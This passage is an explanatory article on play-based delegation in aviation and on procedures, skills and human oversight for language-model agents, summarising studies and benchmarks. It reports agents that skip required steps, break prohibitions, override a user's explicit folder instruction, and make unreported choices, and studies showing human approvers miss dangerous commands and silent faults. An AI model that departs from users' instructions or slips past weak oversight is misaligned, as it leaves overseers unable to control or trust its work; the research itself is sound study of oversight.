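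The cockpit tablet kept most of the ground station's play functions, including the reasons behind each recommendation, the sliders for adjusting weights and the electronic checklist. The checklist followed the quick reference handbook, the crew's book of procedures for faults and emergencies, but added steps for the automation to perform. Pages for approach charts and runway information replaced the list of 30 aircraft, which had no use in a cockpit.

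Each pilot made three flights with all of these tools and three with a reduced version. The reduced version had the same plays and also suggested four airports, but it didn't explain its suggestions, had no sliders, and used paper checklists. A pilot who disliked all four airports had to plan a diversion without the planner.

As in NASA's test of the ground station, participants called plays in both conditions, so the results can't show what the plays contributed. Every event also had a matching play, so the study did not test a non-optimal play environment.

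### What the airline pilots did with the tools

Pilots took almost exactly as long to resolve an event with the full tools as with the reduced ones. The main differences were in where they looked and, less clearly, in which airports they accepted.

| Measure | Reduced tools | Full tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 34% | 47% |
| Share of time on paper documents | 18% | 10% |
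| Pilots who took the top-ranked airport in a severe event | 6 | 4 |
| Pilots who rejected all the suggested airports in a severe event | 3 | 4 |

The shift from paper to tablet is unsurprising, because the researchers had moved the checklist to the tablet. The time pilots spent looking at the aircraft's instruments did not differ significantly between the two versions. That time matters more for safety, since a pilot absorbed in a tablet may miss a change in speed or altitude.

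After each flight, pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The ratings averaged about 46 for severe events and 33 for the others. The full tools did not significantly change workload or rated situation awareness. Battiste and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots reported lower workload with the new tools, but in their results section they report no difference in workload, situation awareness or trust. When Cover and colleagues divided the pilots by flying experience, workload ratings in both groups tended to be slightly higher with the full tools.

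Pilots nevertheless strongly preferred the full tools on four of five questions in the final questionnaire, with situation awareness the exception. Many said the planner was useful for confirming what they already intended to do. Deciding before consulting the planner may protect them from the problem Layton and colleagues found, in which an early recommendation influenced what pilots examined next.

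Few pilots negotiated with the planner as its designers had hoped. Five of the 12 never moved a slider, and three moved one at every level of severity. Most pilots accepted the top-ranked airport in minor events, but most did not in severe events. Strybel and colleagues suggest that seeing the planner's reasons matters less when a pilot has to decide quickly. The weights may also have been poorly suited to the severe events, or the pilots may have had an airport in mind before they looked at the ranking. The counts do not show whether the airports they chose instead were better.

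The tablet's traffic map did not display storms, so pilots could not see the reason for some of the planner's routes. The planner sometimes seemed to route the aircraft around clear sky, and pilots questioned the route. They asked for weather on the map. They also asked for voice control that understood ordinary speech, because the prototype accepted only set phrases, which the researchers had printed on a laminated card.

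Strybel and colleagues also found that, with the full tools, pilots who spent a larger share of their time on the tablet reported a lower workload. The researchers took this as a sign that the tools helped those who used them, but pilots who were coping well may have had more time to look at a tablet. The correlation also shrank to −0.28 and was only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for situation awareness.

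### A Playbook for an automated co-pilot

The tablet's plays mainly helped with a diversion. In 2021, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa reported a more ambitious use of plays, in which a lone pilot directed an automated co-pilot. Michael Matessa had also worked on NASA's reduced-crew concept and on the tablet study.

The design began with an analysis of what the second pilot does today. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021), in *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations*, used documents, interviews and pilot evaluations to identify the duties automation would have to take over. They divided the work into managing the team, the aircraft's systems and the flight. Some of these duties are not on any checklist, such as noticing if the other pilot falls ill, so an automated co-pilot would have to check on the human pilot. The two would also have to divide the tasks differently if the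 pilot's performance declined.

Twenty pilots then tried a prototype single-pilot cockpit in a flight simulator. They could use the Playbook interface to call a play, modify it together with the automated co-pilot, and reassign tasks during the flight. In a hypothetical engine failure, a pilot might fly and handle the radio while the software ran the checklist and searched for an airport. If the radio calls became too demanding, the pilot could hand over the flying as well.

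The evaluation's aims were to gather pilots' reactions, compare the experience with flying beside a human colleague, and check the requirements from the earlier analysis. It is therefore better evidence of what pilots want than of whether they would fly safely.

Pilots preferred the Playbook interface for working with the automated co-pilot and relied on it to see what the co-pilot was doing and why. They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and saw their own role as monitoring the co-pilot and the flight. They did not expect a much higher workload than in a two-pilot cockpit.

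There are reasons to be cautious about that expectation. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025) cites research in which pilots working alone took longer over checklists and made worse decisions than crews of two. A pilot who delegates nearly everything is also left to monitor passively, which plays were supposed to prevent. Playbook lets pilots avoid this by keeping more tasks for themselves, but these pilots wanted to delegate more.

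### The teaming skills that pilots missed

Some of the 20 pilots changed their views about automated co-pilots after the experiment, but they still preferred to fly with a person. Tokadlı and colleagues say an automated co-pilot needs four skills: communication, coordination, cooperation and cognition (a shared understanding of how to do the work).

Communication was the clearest gap. Pilots wanted the co-pilot to take part in decisions through conversation more like a human's. They also missed the physical presence of a human colleague. In a cockpit today, a pilot can confirm a checklist item by seeing a colleague reach for the switch. Software that changes a setting silently removes this cue, so the display has to show the action instead.

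Judgement was harder to assess. Airline pilots can assume a colleague has a certain level of skill because they know what training that person received. The pilots interviewed had no similar basis for judging software, and thought training would have to explain how the software could help with decisions.

Making the co-pilot more human-like might not solve these problems. Miller argued that plays make automation predictable because both sides share a definition of what a short command allows. A co-pilot that converses easily may lead the captain to expect human judgement. If it falls short, pilots may trust and use it less, a risk Tokadlı and Dorneich noted in 2023.

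### A comparison with long-distance spaceflight

That warning comes from *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, in which Tokadlı and Dorneich compared the single-pilot cockpit with a simulated Mars station. A radio message can take 20 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, so a crew with an urgent fault could not wait for Mission Control. An onboard assistant would have to provide some of the help Mission Control would normally give.

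In the Mars simulation, 44 people worked with such an assistant. One version reported its actions in a single panel with text and sound, while the other gave the same information but also showed the actions graphically throughout the interface. People resolved events faster with the single panel when there was little to do, but faster with the graphical version under a heavy workload, when it spared them from working out what the assistant was doing. A cockpit display that works well on a quiet flight could therefore be the wrong one for an emergency.

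Tokadlı and Dorneich combined the two cases with 12 recent papers and drew up 36 requirements for automated teammates. Several go beyond what a stored play can do. The automation should write procedures for unusual events, tell the crew when a procedure is not solving the problem, and combine steps from several checklists. It could also change who does what during a task, either asking the person for approval or just informing them.

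People in these studies wanted the final say, but they also wanted the automation to learn their preferences and stop asking permission for similar tasks. The trade-off between workload and unpredictability applies here too, since the pilot checks fewer decisions when the software asks less often. Tokadlı and Dorneich write that today's systems fall short of the requirements, which still need testing in realistic conditions.

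### Why a cockpit differs from a drone station

A drone operator can let two aircraft circle while dealing with a third, and can lose one without anyone dying. An airline pilot cannot set the aircraft aside, and calling the wrong play could endanger the people on board. If a pilot called a medical play when the problem was smoke, the planner would favour airports near good hospitals, when the aircraft needs the nearest suitable runway. A play that could shut down an engine would be even more dangerous if the pilot chose the wrong engine.

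Much of the pilot's work also follows rules that others wrote. Checklists set out the response to many faults, and air traffic control has to approve a new route. Amy Pritchett, an engineer who studies how people and automation share work in aviation, pointed out in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that nobody clears an aircraft for take-off and tells it to do whatever it wants. A divert play can only propose a path, whereas Route Recon could choose one and fly it.

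Designers can turn existing checklists into plays, but the checklists leave large gaps. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Plays based only on checklists would not have covered these cases. The proportion without a checklist or procedure may be lower among everyday faults, but a second pilot's help would matter most in major incidents like these.

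The pilot can make up for a missing play only with enough time, awareness and skill. Neogi and colleagues warn that a new division of work can take away any of the three. In their example, the control system of an eight-rotor electric aircraft fails, and it is unclear what a pilot could do to recover the aircraft. Designers therefore cannot simply list the pilot as the backup.

A captain who calls a play remains responsible for the steps that the software performs, and so has to monitor them. Pritchett's group studied such monitoring in a computer model of a drone delivery service, where one vehicle had a failing battery. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. When the modelled agents became busy, they postponed their checks until it was too late. Airline crews guard against this by making cross-checks an explicit duty. That is harder to arrange when one of the two pilots is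 software.

### Where flight-deck plays stand

No play-based system has entered service on an airliner. Pilots use autopilot modes and electronic checklists every day, but these are only some of the parts a play would combine.

Battiste and colleagues had planned to use their tools for urban air mobility, or short flights over cities. Neogi and colleagues' paper concerns the electric aircraft intended for such flights, not airliners, and discusses teamwork between people and machines in general. It describes an MIT analysis of 101 interactions in aerospace systems, some in service and others planned or in prototype. The systems not yet in service tended to have more complex forms of collaboration, such as passing authority back and forth. Few systems of this kind have entered service in safety-critical fields.

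Certification is one obstacle. US rules for large aircraft require cockpit equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene appropriately. A play with known steps may meet this requirement more easily than software that chooses its steps during flight. But designers must also describe how the crew will respond to each failure. They can often rely on experience for a conventional cockpit, while a new division of work requires new evidence, and tests with a dozen pilots responding to scripted events provide little of it.

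Regulators have not allowed single-pilot airline flights either, and the US two-pilot rule remains in force. The *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, covers both single-pilot flight and a more limited arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. In the limited arrangement, one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies. In 2025 EASA concluded that research had not sufficiently shown this to be as safe as two-pilot flight in today's cockpits.

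Research continues on the tools a reduced crew would need. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a cockpit "teaming display" with different levels of automation and reported promising initial results. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz) describes an assistant that DLR researchers had built earlier for choosing alternate airports. Like NASA's divert planner, it gathers the relevant facts after a failure so that a lone pilot does not have to. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) still treats reduced crews as a concept under discussion.

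NASA's researchers have also become less definite about the end goal. The agency's 2018 presentation on plays called them a path to full autonomy, but Neogi and colleagues write that it is unsettled whether to aim for full autonomy or the safest division of work between people and machines. For the new electric aircraft, they recommend starting with operations whose public benefit justifies some unknown risk, such as wildfire fighting or hurricane relief.

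## Stored procedures for language-model agents

A play built from a cockpit checklist does not help with a fault that the checklist omits. A language-model agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and using software tools, can at least attempt a task that has no written procedure. People still write procedures for these agents because a model with broad knowledge may not know how specialists do a particular job. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of estimating flood risk from American river data. Agents without guidance improvised rough statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. When they could read a procedure that named the standard statistical method and the code for it, they succeeded in 68.5%.

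### SayCan's menu of robot skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a paper by Google researchers, presented SayCan, an early system of this kind that directed a robot. SayCan gave a language model a fixed menu of skills the robot had already learned, such as finding an object or picking it up. At each step, the language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the person's request, and a separate value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the robot's current situation. The system multiplied the two estimates, ran the skill with the highest product, and repeated the process.

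In an example with invented figures, someone tells a robot about a spilled drink. The language model rates "wipe the table" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. Wiping has a 0.1 chance of success because the robot has no sponge yet, while finding a sponge has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each rating by the chance of success gives 0.06 for wiping and 0.27 for finding a sponge, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

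Designers had defined the skills in advance, as they do with plays, but the person did not call one by name. The value functions filled part of the role of Playbook's planner, but they evaluated one step at a time rather than a whole plan.

### Workflows, skills and learned libraries

The most rigid way to give a language-model agent a procedure is to write a program that calls the model at set points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes such workflows as sequences of model calls, searches and tool use, with branches between them. In a hypothetical refund workflow, the model extracts the order number from a customer's email, ordinary code looks up the order, and the model drafts a reply. The code then sends any refund over $100 to a staff member. The model can vary the wording of the reply but cannot skip the lookup, because the program controls the order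 of the steps.

A written procedure leaves more to the model. The best-known format is Agent Skills, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and published as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with a text file that begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains how an agent uses one, with a skill for PDF documents as the example:

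1. At the start of a session, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, but not the instructions.
2. The user asks for something, such as filling in a PDF form.
3. If the model judges that the PDF skill is relevant, it opens the file and reads the instructions.
4. The instructions mention a second file about forms, which the model can open if it needs to.
5. The model does the task. It can run a script from the folder that lists the form's fields, which is more reliable than having the model find them by reading.

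Loading the text in stages lets an agent have many skills installed without reading them all. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the program that manages this loading, gives the model its tools and decides what text it receives. The format spread quickly, and Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly shared skills, including some duplicates.

In the third approach, software writes the procedures from an agent's own attempts. Some systems store working programs, and others store descriptions of a series of steps. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls its stored instructions "playbooks". An agent attempts some tasks, a reflection step draws lessons from the attempts, and a curation step adds the lessons to the playbook. The model reads this growing playbook as advice, and nobody calls an item from it by name, so the word means something different here than in Miller's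 Playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also has software improve the method of collecting lessons. It reports higher training accuracy than the earlier system with about a fifth as many practice runs.

### How they compare with plays

| | Playbook play | Coded workflow | Written skill | Learned library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Designers | Programmers | Anyone, including strangers online | Software, from past attempts |
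| Who calls it? | The operator | A user or another program | Usually the model, sometimes the user | Usually the model or a search program |
| Are its parameters explicit? | Yes, such as a target and a home base | Usually | Often not; the model infers them from the request | Often not |
| Does a planner check feasibility? | Yes, for the whole plan | No, unless programmers add checks | Usually not | Usually not, though some systems test a procedure before storing it |
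| Can the automation depart from it? | Only within the options in the task model | Only in steps left to the model | Yes | Yes |

The most important difference is that an agent may select a skill and reinterpret it without the user knowing. An operator who calls Route Recon knows which play is running and roughly what it permits. Someone who asks an agent for a sales report may not know that it has opened a skill for sales reports or which steps it followed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* that agents may skip instructions, adapt them or add their own steps. An agent may also apply the same skill differently depending on what it has stored from earlier work, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). A user can therefore predict less from the name of a skill than an operator can from the name of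 a play.

This weakens the contract that Miller saw in calling a play. That contract helps a supervisor trace what went wrong, but when an agent's report is wrong, the user may first have to search a long log to find out whether the agent followed any procedure.

Designers could remove some of these differences. Claude Code and Codex already let a user call a skill by typing its name. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a design in which each skill lists its inputs and prerequisites. The agent asks for any missing information and may refer the matter to a person if the system rejects an action. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that records which version of a skill the agent used for each task.

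A feasibility check would be harder to add. Playbook's planner relied on a formal model of tasks and resources, but most skills are written in prose and give a planner no comparable model to calculate with. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) still lists finding skills that fit together into a workable plan as an open problem.

### Whether procedures improve results

SkillsBench tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with expert-chosen skills and three times without. Scripts checked the results. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Natural science gained the most, at 28.8 points, while software engineering gained 11.6.

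The design of Li and colleagues' benchmark favours skills. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could do without guidance and tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter for quality. The results are good evidence that a well-written procedure can help with specialist work, but they probably overstate what a typical skill would add to a typical task.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 98 public software-engineering skills and wrote ten tasks to suit each one. They ran every task with and without the skill under four combinations of model and harness. In the runs with a skill, they called it by name, much as an operator calls a play. Agents passed an average of 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them.

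Of the 98 skills, four significantly improved scores, two significantly lowered them, and 92 had no statistically significant effect. At the usual 5% threshold, 98 tests would produce about five significant results by chance, but the two largest effects are less likely to be due to chance. A skill for a library that reads configuration settings raised the score by 17.7 points, because agents without it often wrote their own inferior code instead of using the library. A skill for running several operations at once in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

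The two benchmarks' results are compatible if skills help mainly by supplying steps that an agent would otherwise omit. Models already have extensive programming knowledge, so skills have fewer missing steps to supply for programming tasks.

### Learning from past attempts

How past experience is stored also affects how often agents succeed. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents records of earlier attempts either as a cleaned-up account of the work or as a skill distilled from it. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 59.1% with no help and 55.9% with the account. The skill's lead over the account was statistically significant, but its lead over no help was small.

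A raw record can hurt performance much more. In *EconSkills* (2026), agents looked up live economic data on websites. A skill extracted from a similar task raised their success rate from 41.0% to 49.3%, but a single raw record of such a task reduced it to 7.0%. Runs with the raw record averaged eight steps instead of 20, so the agents may have stopped too early. Like a macro, a record of one attempt preserves details that were right only on that occasion.

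How well a skill works also depends on whether it was made from successful or failed attempts. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded 59% of the time without help, 75% with skills made from five successes, and 52% with skills made from five failures.

Agents were also poor at writing procedures before doing the work. Li and colleagues had an agent write skills for a task, then gave those skills to a fresh agent. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the second agent never found the skills, and sometimes the first agent used up the attempt writing them.

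### When the agent has to find the right procedure

The operator chooses which play to call. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as an agent takes over that choice. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times under each condition.

| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% |
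| The right skills, with the agent free to ignore them | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A searchable collection of about 34,000, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same collection without the right ones | 38.4% |

The right skills improved the agent's performance by 20 points when it had to load them, but by only eight when it had to pick them out from distracting ones. Even without distracting skills, it loaded all the right ones in only 49% of runs. A user who called the right skill by name would avoid much of this loss, but would have to know the library well, which was already a burden for IMPACT's operators, who had 25 plays.

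Agents that choose the wrong skills do not always get worse results. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from five to 100, the proportion of correct skills among those agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but their success rate hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often opened several skills, and a related one may have helped almost as much as the right one. This makes it even harder for a user to tell which procedure shaped the result.

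### Procedures that nearly fit

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that an agent failed with one skill but completed with a different skill or none. After inspecting the runs, they attributed 125 failures to skills. Only two of these arose because the skill did not apply to the task at all. In 86 cases, a skill on the right topic led the agent to get a required part wrong or leave it out, and in another 24 the agent put its work in the wrong place. In one task, the agent had to report net exports as a percentage of GDP, but it calculated the ratio without multiplying by 100.

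The figure of two probably understates the danger of irrelevant skills, because Dong, Gao and colleagues had filtered out skills whose descriptions did not resemble the task, and the agent could decline to load the rest. But most sensible systems for finding skills would do the same, so in practice the remaining failures are likely to come from skills that seem to fit the task.

Han, Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which such a skill overrode the user's explicit instruction. The user asked the agent to create four files in a folder named "ci". Without the skill, the agent did so and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but with a different location at the top. The agent copied that location along with the rest of the template, and 14 checks failed. In the terms of play-based delegation, the folder was a stipulation, and the agent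 followed the template instead.

Skills can also waste effort without causing a failure. Dong, Gao and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used far more time or computation than in a comparison run. The most common cause was unnecessary or repeated checking.

### Whether improvisation removes brittleness

A capable model can sometimes recognise an unhelpful procedure and work around it. When Liu and colleagues removed the right skills from their collection, Claude Opus 4.6 still did three points better than with no skills, while two weaker models did slightly worse than with none. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), another weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 48.0% to 39.5% on spreadsheet tasks when it used a skill written for a stronger agent. The skill left out steps that the stronger agent would take without being told.

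SkillsBench also contains less evidence of harm than the number of tasks affected suggests. Average success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the largest fall was 7.4 points, or four successes out of 54 attempts, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues' inspection of the runs gives better grounds for concern, because in some runs a skill led the agent towards an elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked.

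An agent that is free to work around a bad procedure can also depart from a good one. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a skill that required some actions and prohibited others. In Claude Code, the three strongest models opened the right skill on 94% to 97% of tasks, but they met only 61% to 63% of its requirements and respected about 71% of its prohibitions. Compliance would be higher in ordinary work, because the researchers chose requirements that a model would not meet by default and made the prohibited shortcuts tempting. Still, opening a procedure is poor evidence that a model will follow it. Repeating the neglected instructions more forcefully may not help much. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), this rescued an average of only 16% of failed attempts.

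Improvisation therefore helps more in non-optimal play environments where no procedure exists than in those where a procedure exists but fits poorly. Without a procedure, a capable agent can still attempt the task, whereas Playbook could only offer the plays it had. With a poorly fitting procedure, the agent may correct it, follow it into an error, or skip an essential step, and in each case the user may receive a spreadsheet that looks finished. A poor fit could also be hard to notice with Route Recon, but the operator at least knew which play might be at fault.

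None of these tests measured whether people notice such errors. Scripts or other models graded the work, using answers and criteria that a user would not have. The concern that users will miss a poorly fitting procedure is based on older research into automation bias and on the fact that agents do not have to show which procedure they used.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) found that 87 of 947 paired tests went worse with a skill than without it. The record of each run made it possible to separate skills the agent never found from those it found and misused. A clearer description might fix the first problem but not the second. A practical first step would be to show users which skill the agent chose and which steps it skipped, which would help them catch either problem.

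Most published tests used models from earlier in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may follow procedures more faithfully or judge better when to abandon them. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to compare hand-picked skills with skills the agent must find for itself, running Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and nine other models under four harnesses. As of November 2026, they had published the design but no results.

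## Giving a language-model agent an open-ended goal

A user who has no skill or workflow for a job can still tell an agent what outcome they want. The agent then has to interpret the request, choose a method, carry it out and decide when to consult the user. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls this "open-ended delegation". The agent may break the objective into parts and pursue its own sub-goals. In "atomic execution", it instead follows strict specifications for a narrow task.

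### From a request to a finished job

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues describe a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files. It deals with a request as follows:

1. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, judges whether the request is clear. If it isn't, the Orchestrator asks the user a question.
2. The Orchestrator writes a plan in plain language and assigns each step to a specialised agent, such as one that operates a web browser.
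3. The user edits the plan or accepts it.
4. While the agents work, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If it doesn't, the Orchestrator writes a new one for the user to approve.
5. The user receives the answer and any files, and can look back through what the agents did.

A language model makes these judgements without the formal model that Playbook's planner had, so the agent asks only about gaps that it notices.

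Designers also have to decide how readily an agent should ask the user. Mozannar and colleagues instruct Magentic-UI to do its best on its own before asking. They chose this rule by testing the system informally, because they had no data on when the agent should interrupt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments.

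When an agent makes choices without asking the user, the user may never learn about them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring software can find such choices in long tasks. The choices include assumptions the agent made because the requirements were incomplete, and departures from the user's instructions.

### Booking a work trip

Suppose someone in Munich tells an agent, "Get me to Thursday's 10 a.m. meeting in Berlin and home again." The agent finds four ways to do it, with invented prices:

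- an overnight coach that arrives at 7 a.m., for €60
- a flight on Thursday morning, for €140
- a train on Wednesday and a hotel, for €270 with refundable bookings
- a flight on Wednesday and a hotel, for €350 with refundable bookings

All four satisfy the request. An agent that assumes cheaper is better will book the coach, and the traveller will reach the meeting on time but exhausted. Stating a goal is one of Miller's five forms of delegation, and each of the other four settles something that the goal alone leaves open.

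| The user adds | What this settles | What the agent still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A plan: travel the day before, stay overnight, return after the meeting | No coach and no morning flight | Train or plane, type of fare, hotel |
| A prohibition: buy nothing non-refundable | No cheap fixed tickets | Train or plane, hotel |
| A stipulation: stay at the hotel opposite the client's office | The hotel | Train or plane |
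| A priority: saving an hour is worth up to €50 | The train, if the flight saves one hour for €80 more | Departure times and seats |

The additions also affect what happens when something goes wrong. If the hotel is full, the agent must report this instead of quietly booking the one next door. If a strike stops Wednesday's trains, the agent can switch to the Wednesday flight, which still fits the plan. But if nobody can travel on Wednesday, an agent that must follow the plan can only report failure, while an agent with only the goal would book Thursday's flight, which still arrives in time for the meeting.

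Each addition therefore makes the trip more predictable but may rule out a way to rescue it. The user also has to think of each addition in advance. None of the four determines whether the agent has the authority to pay without asking.

### Ways to take back control

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, identifies four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before the work starts, plan with the agent, watch and intervene during the work, and review the result.

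Mozannar and colleagues illustrate several of these with an employee who asks Magentic-UI to book a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the booking link in the plan before accepting it. During the booking, the employee takes over the agent's browser to choose a different seat, then hands it back. The agent stops to ask for payment details and approval, and afterwards the employee can trace its actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

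Magentic-UI decides which actions need approval based on how hard they are to undo. Developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. The effects of clicking a button vary widely, so a separate language model judges each click.

Standing permissions save the user from answering the same question repeatedly. Magentic-UI users can list websites the agent may visit freely, and Claude Code users can allow certain commands. But a rule may permit more than its author realises. For example, permission to run any Python program is close to permission to do anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), such broad rules are common.

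### User studies of plan editing and oversight

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two of these controls separately. The study divided 248 people into four groups, who used an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. One group could edit the agent's plan before it started. Another could approve each action as it ran, give feedback or specify a different action. The third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

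| Task | Neither | Oversee steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Neither control improved results consistently, and whether one helped depended on where the agent went wrong. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the software carried out only one action per step, so it missed one. People could fix this by editing the plan, though few did. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help there, and overseeing the steps raised the success rate from 6%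 to only 23%.

Editing also did harm. The plans for the alarms, flights and Japan trip already had the highest possible quality score, and changes lowered it on average. For the alarms, people who could edit got correct results significantly less often.

Involvement did not make people better judges of the agent either. The original currency plan failed every time, yet in the two groups that could not edit it, only 11% and 20% of people said they did not trust it. Involvement also raised several parts of the workload score. A correct result earned participants a bonus of only five pence, so people might take more care with their own money.

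A user can help more by supplying knowledge that the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 research questions, with a second language model playing the user. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% when the simulated user had notes on how to solve each one. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks but relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18% of them, so some of the improvement came from the simulated user answering the question.

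Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 real people run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium passes. Participants often edited the plans to add personal preferences. Several wanted to approve payments, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. One noticed that the agent was not getting prices from the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

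Because people cannot foresee every choice before work begins, *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) let users change the plan as results came in, repeat a step, or take over a step themselves. Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface, both running the same agent, on tasks from their own projects. They rated Cocoa statistically significantly easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly.

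With Cocoa, the researchers edited 28 of 86 completed steps and changed who would do 15 of them. They spent about a third of the session just inspecting the agent's output, compared with more than half with chat. Cocoa kept them more involved, but the ratings cannot show whether this improved their research.

More recent work suggests that people still miss errors that nothing draws to their attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that passed them. People readily caught the faults that failed the checks but often missed the silent ones, while remaining confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A hotel booked for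 the wrong Thursday would be a silent fault, since the confirmation would look normal.

### How people supervise coding agents at work

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

With experience, many people stop approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced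 users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs that need more correction, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems they missed.

People seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its requests to take an action but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence that users were careless.

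An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence. Researchers replaced one approval request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so 110 would have got past both.

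The testers weren't risking their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify making the automatic check the default in August 2026. But a gap this large is hard to explain by low stakes alone. It suggests that frequent approval requests are a poor safeguard, even when the danger is obvious. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approving single actions is also hard to do well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, while remembering the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state. Current interfaces do little to help. A plan may be easier to judge because it is closer to the level at which people think about the job.

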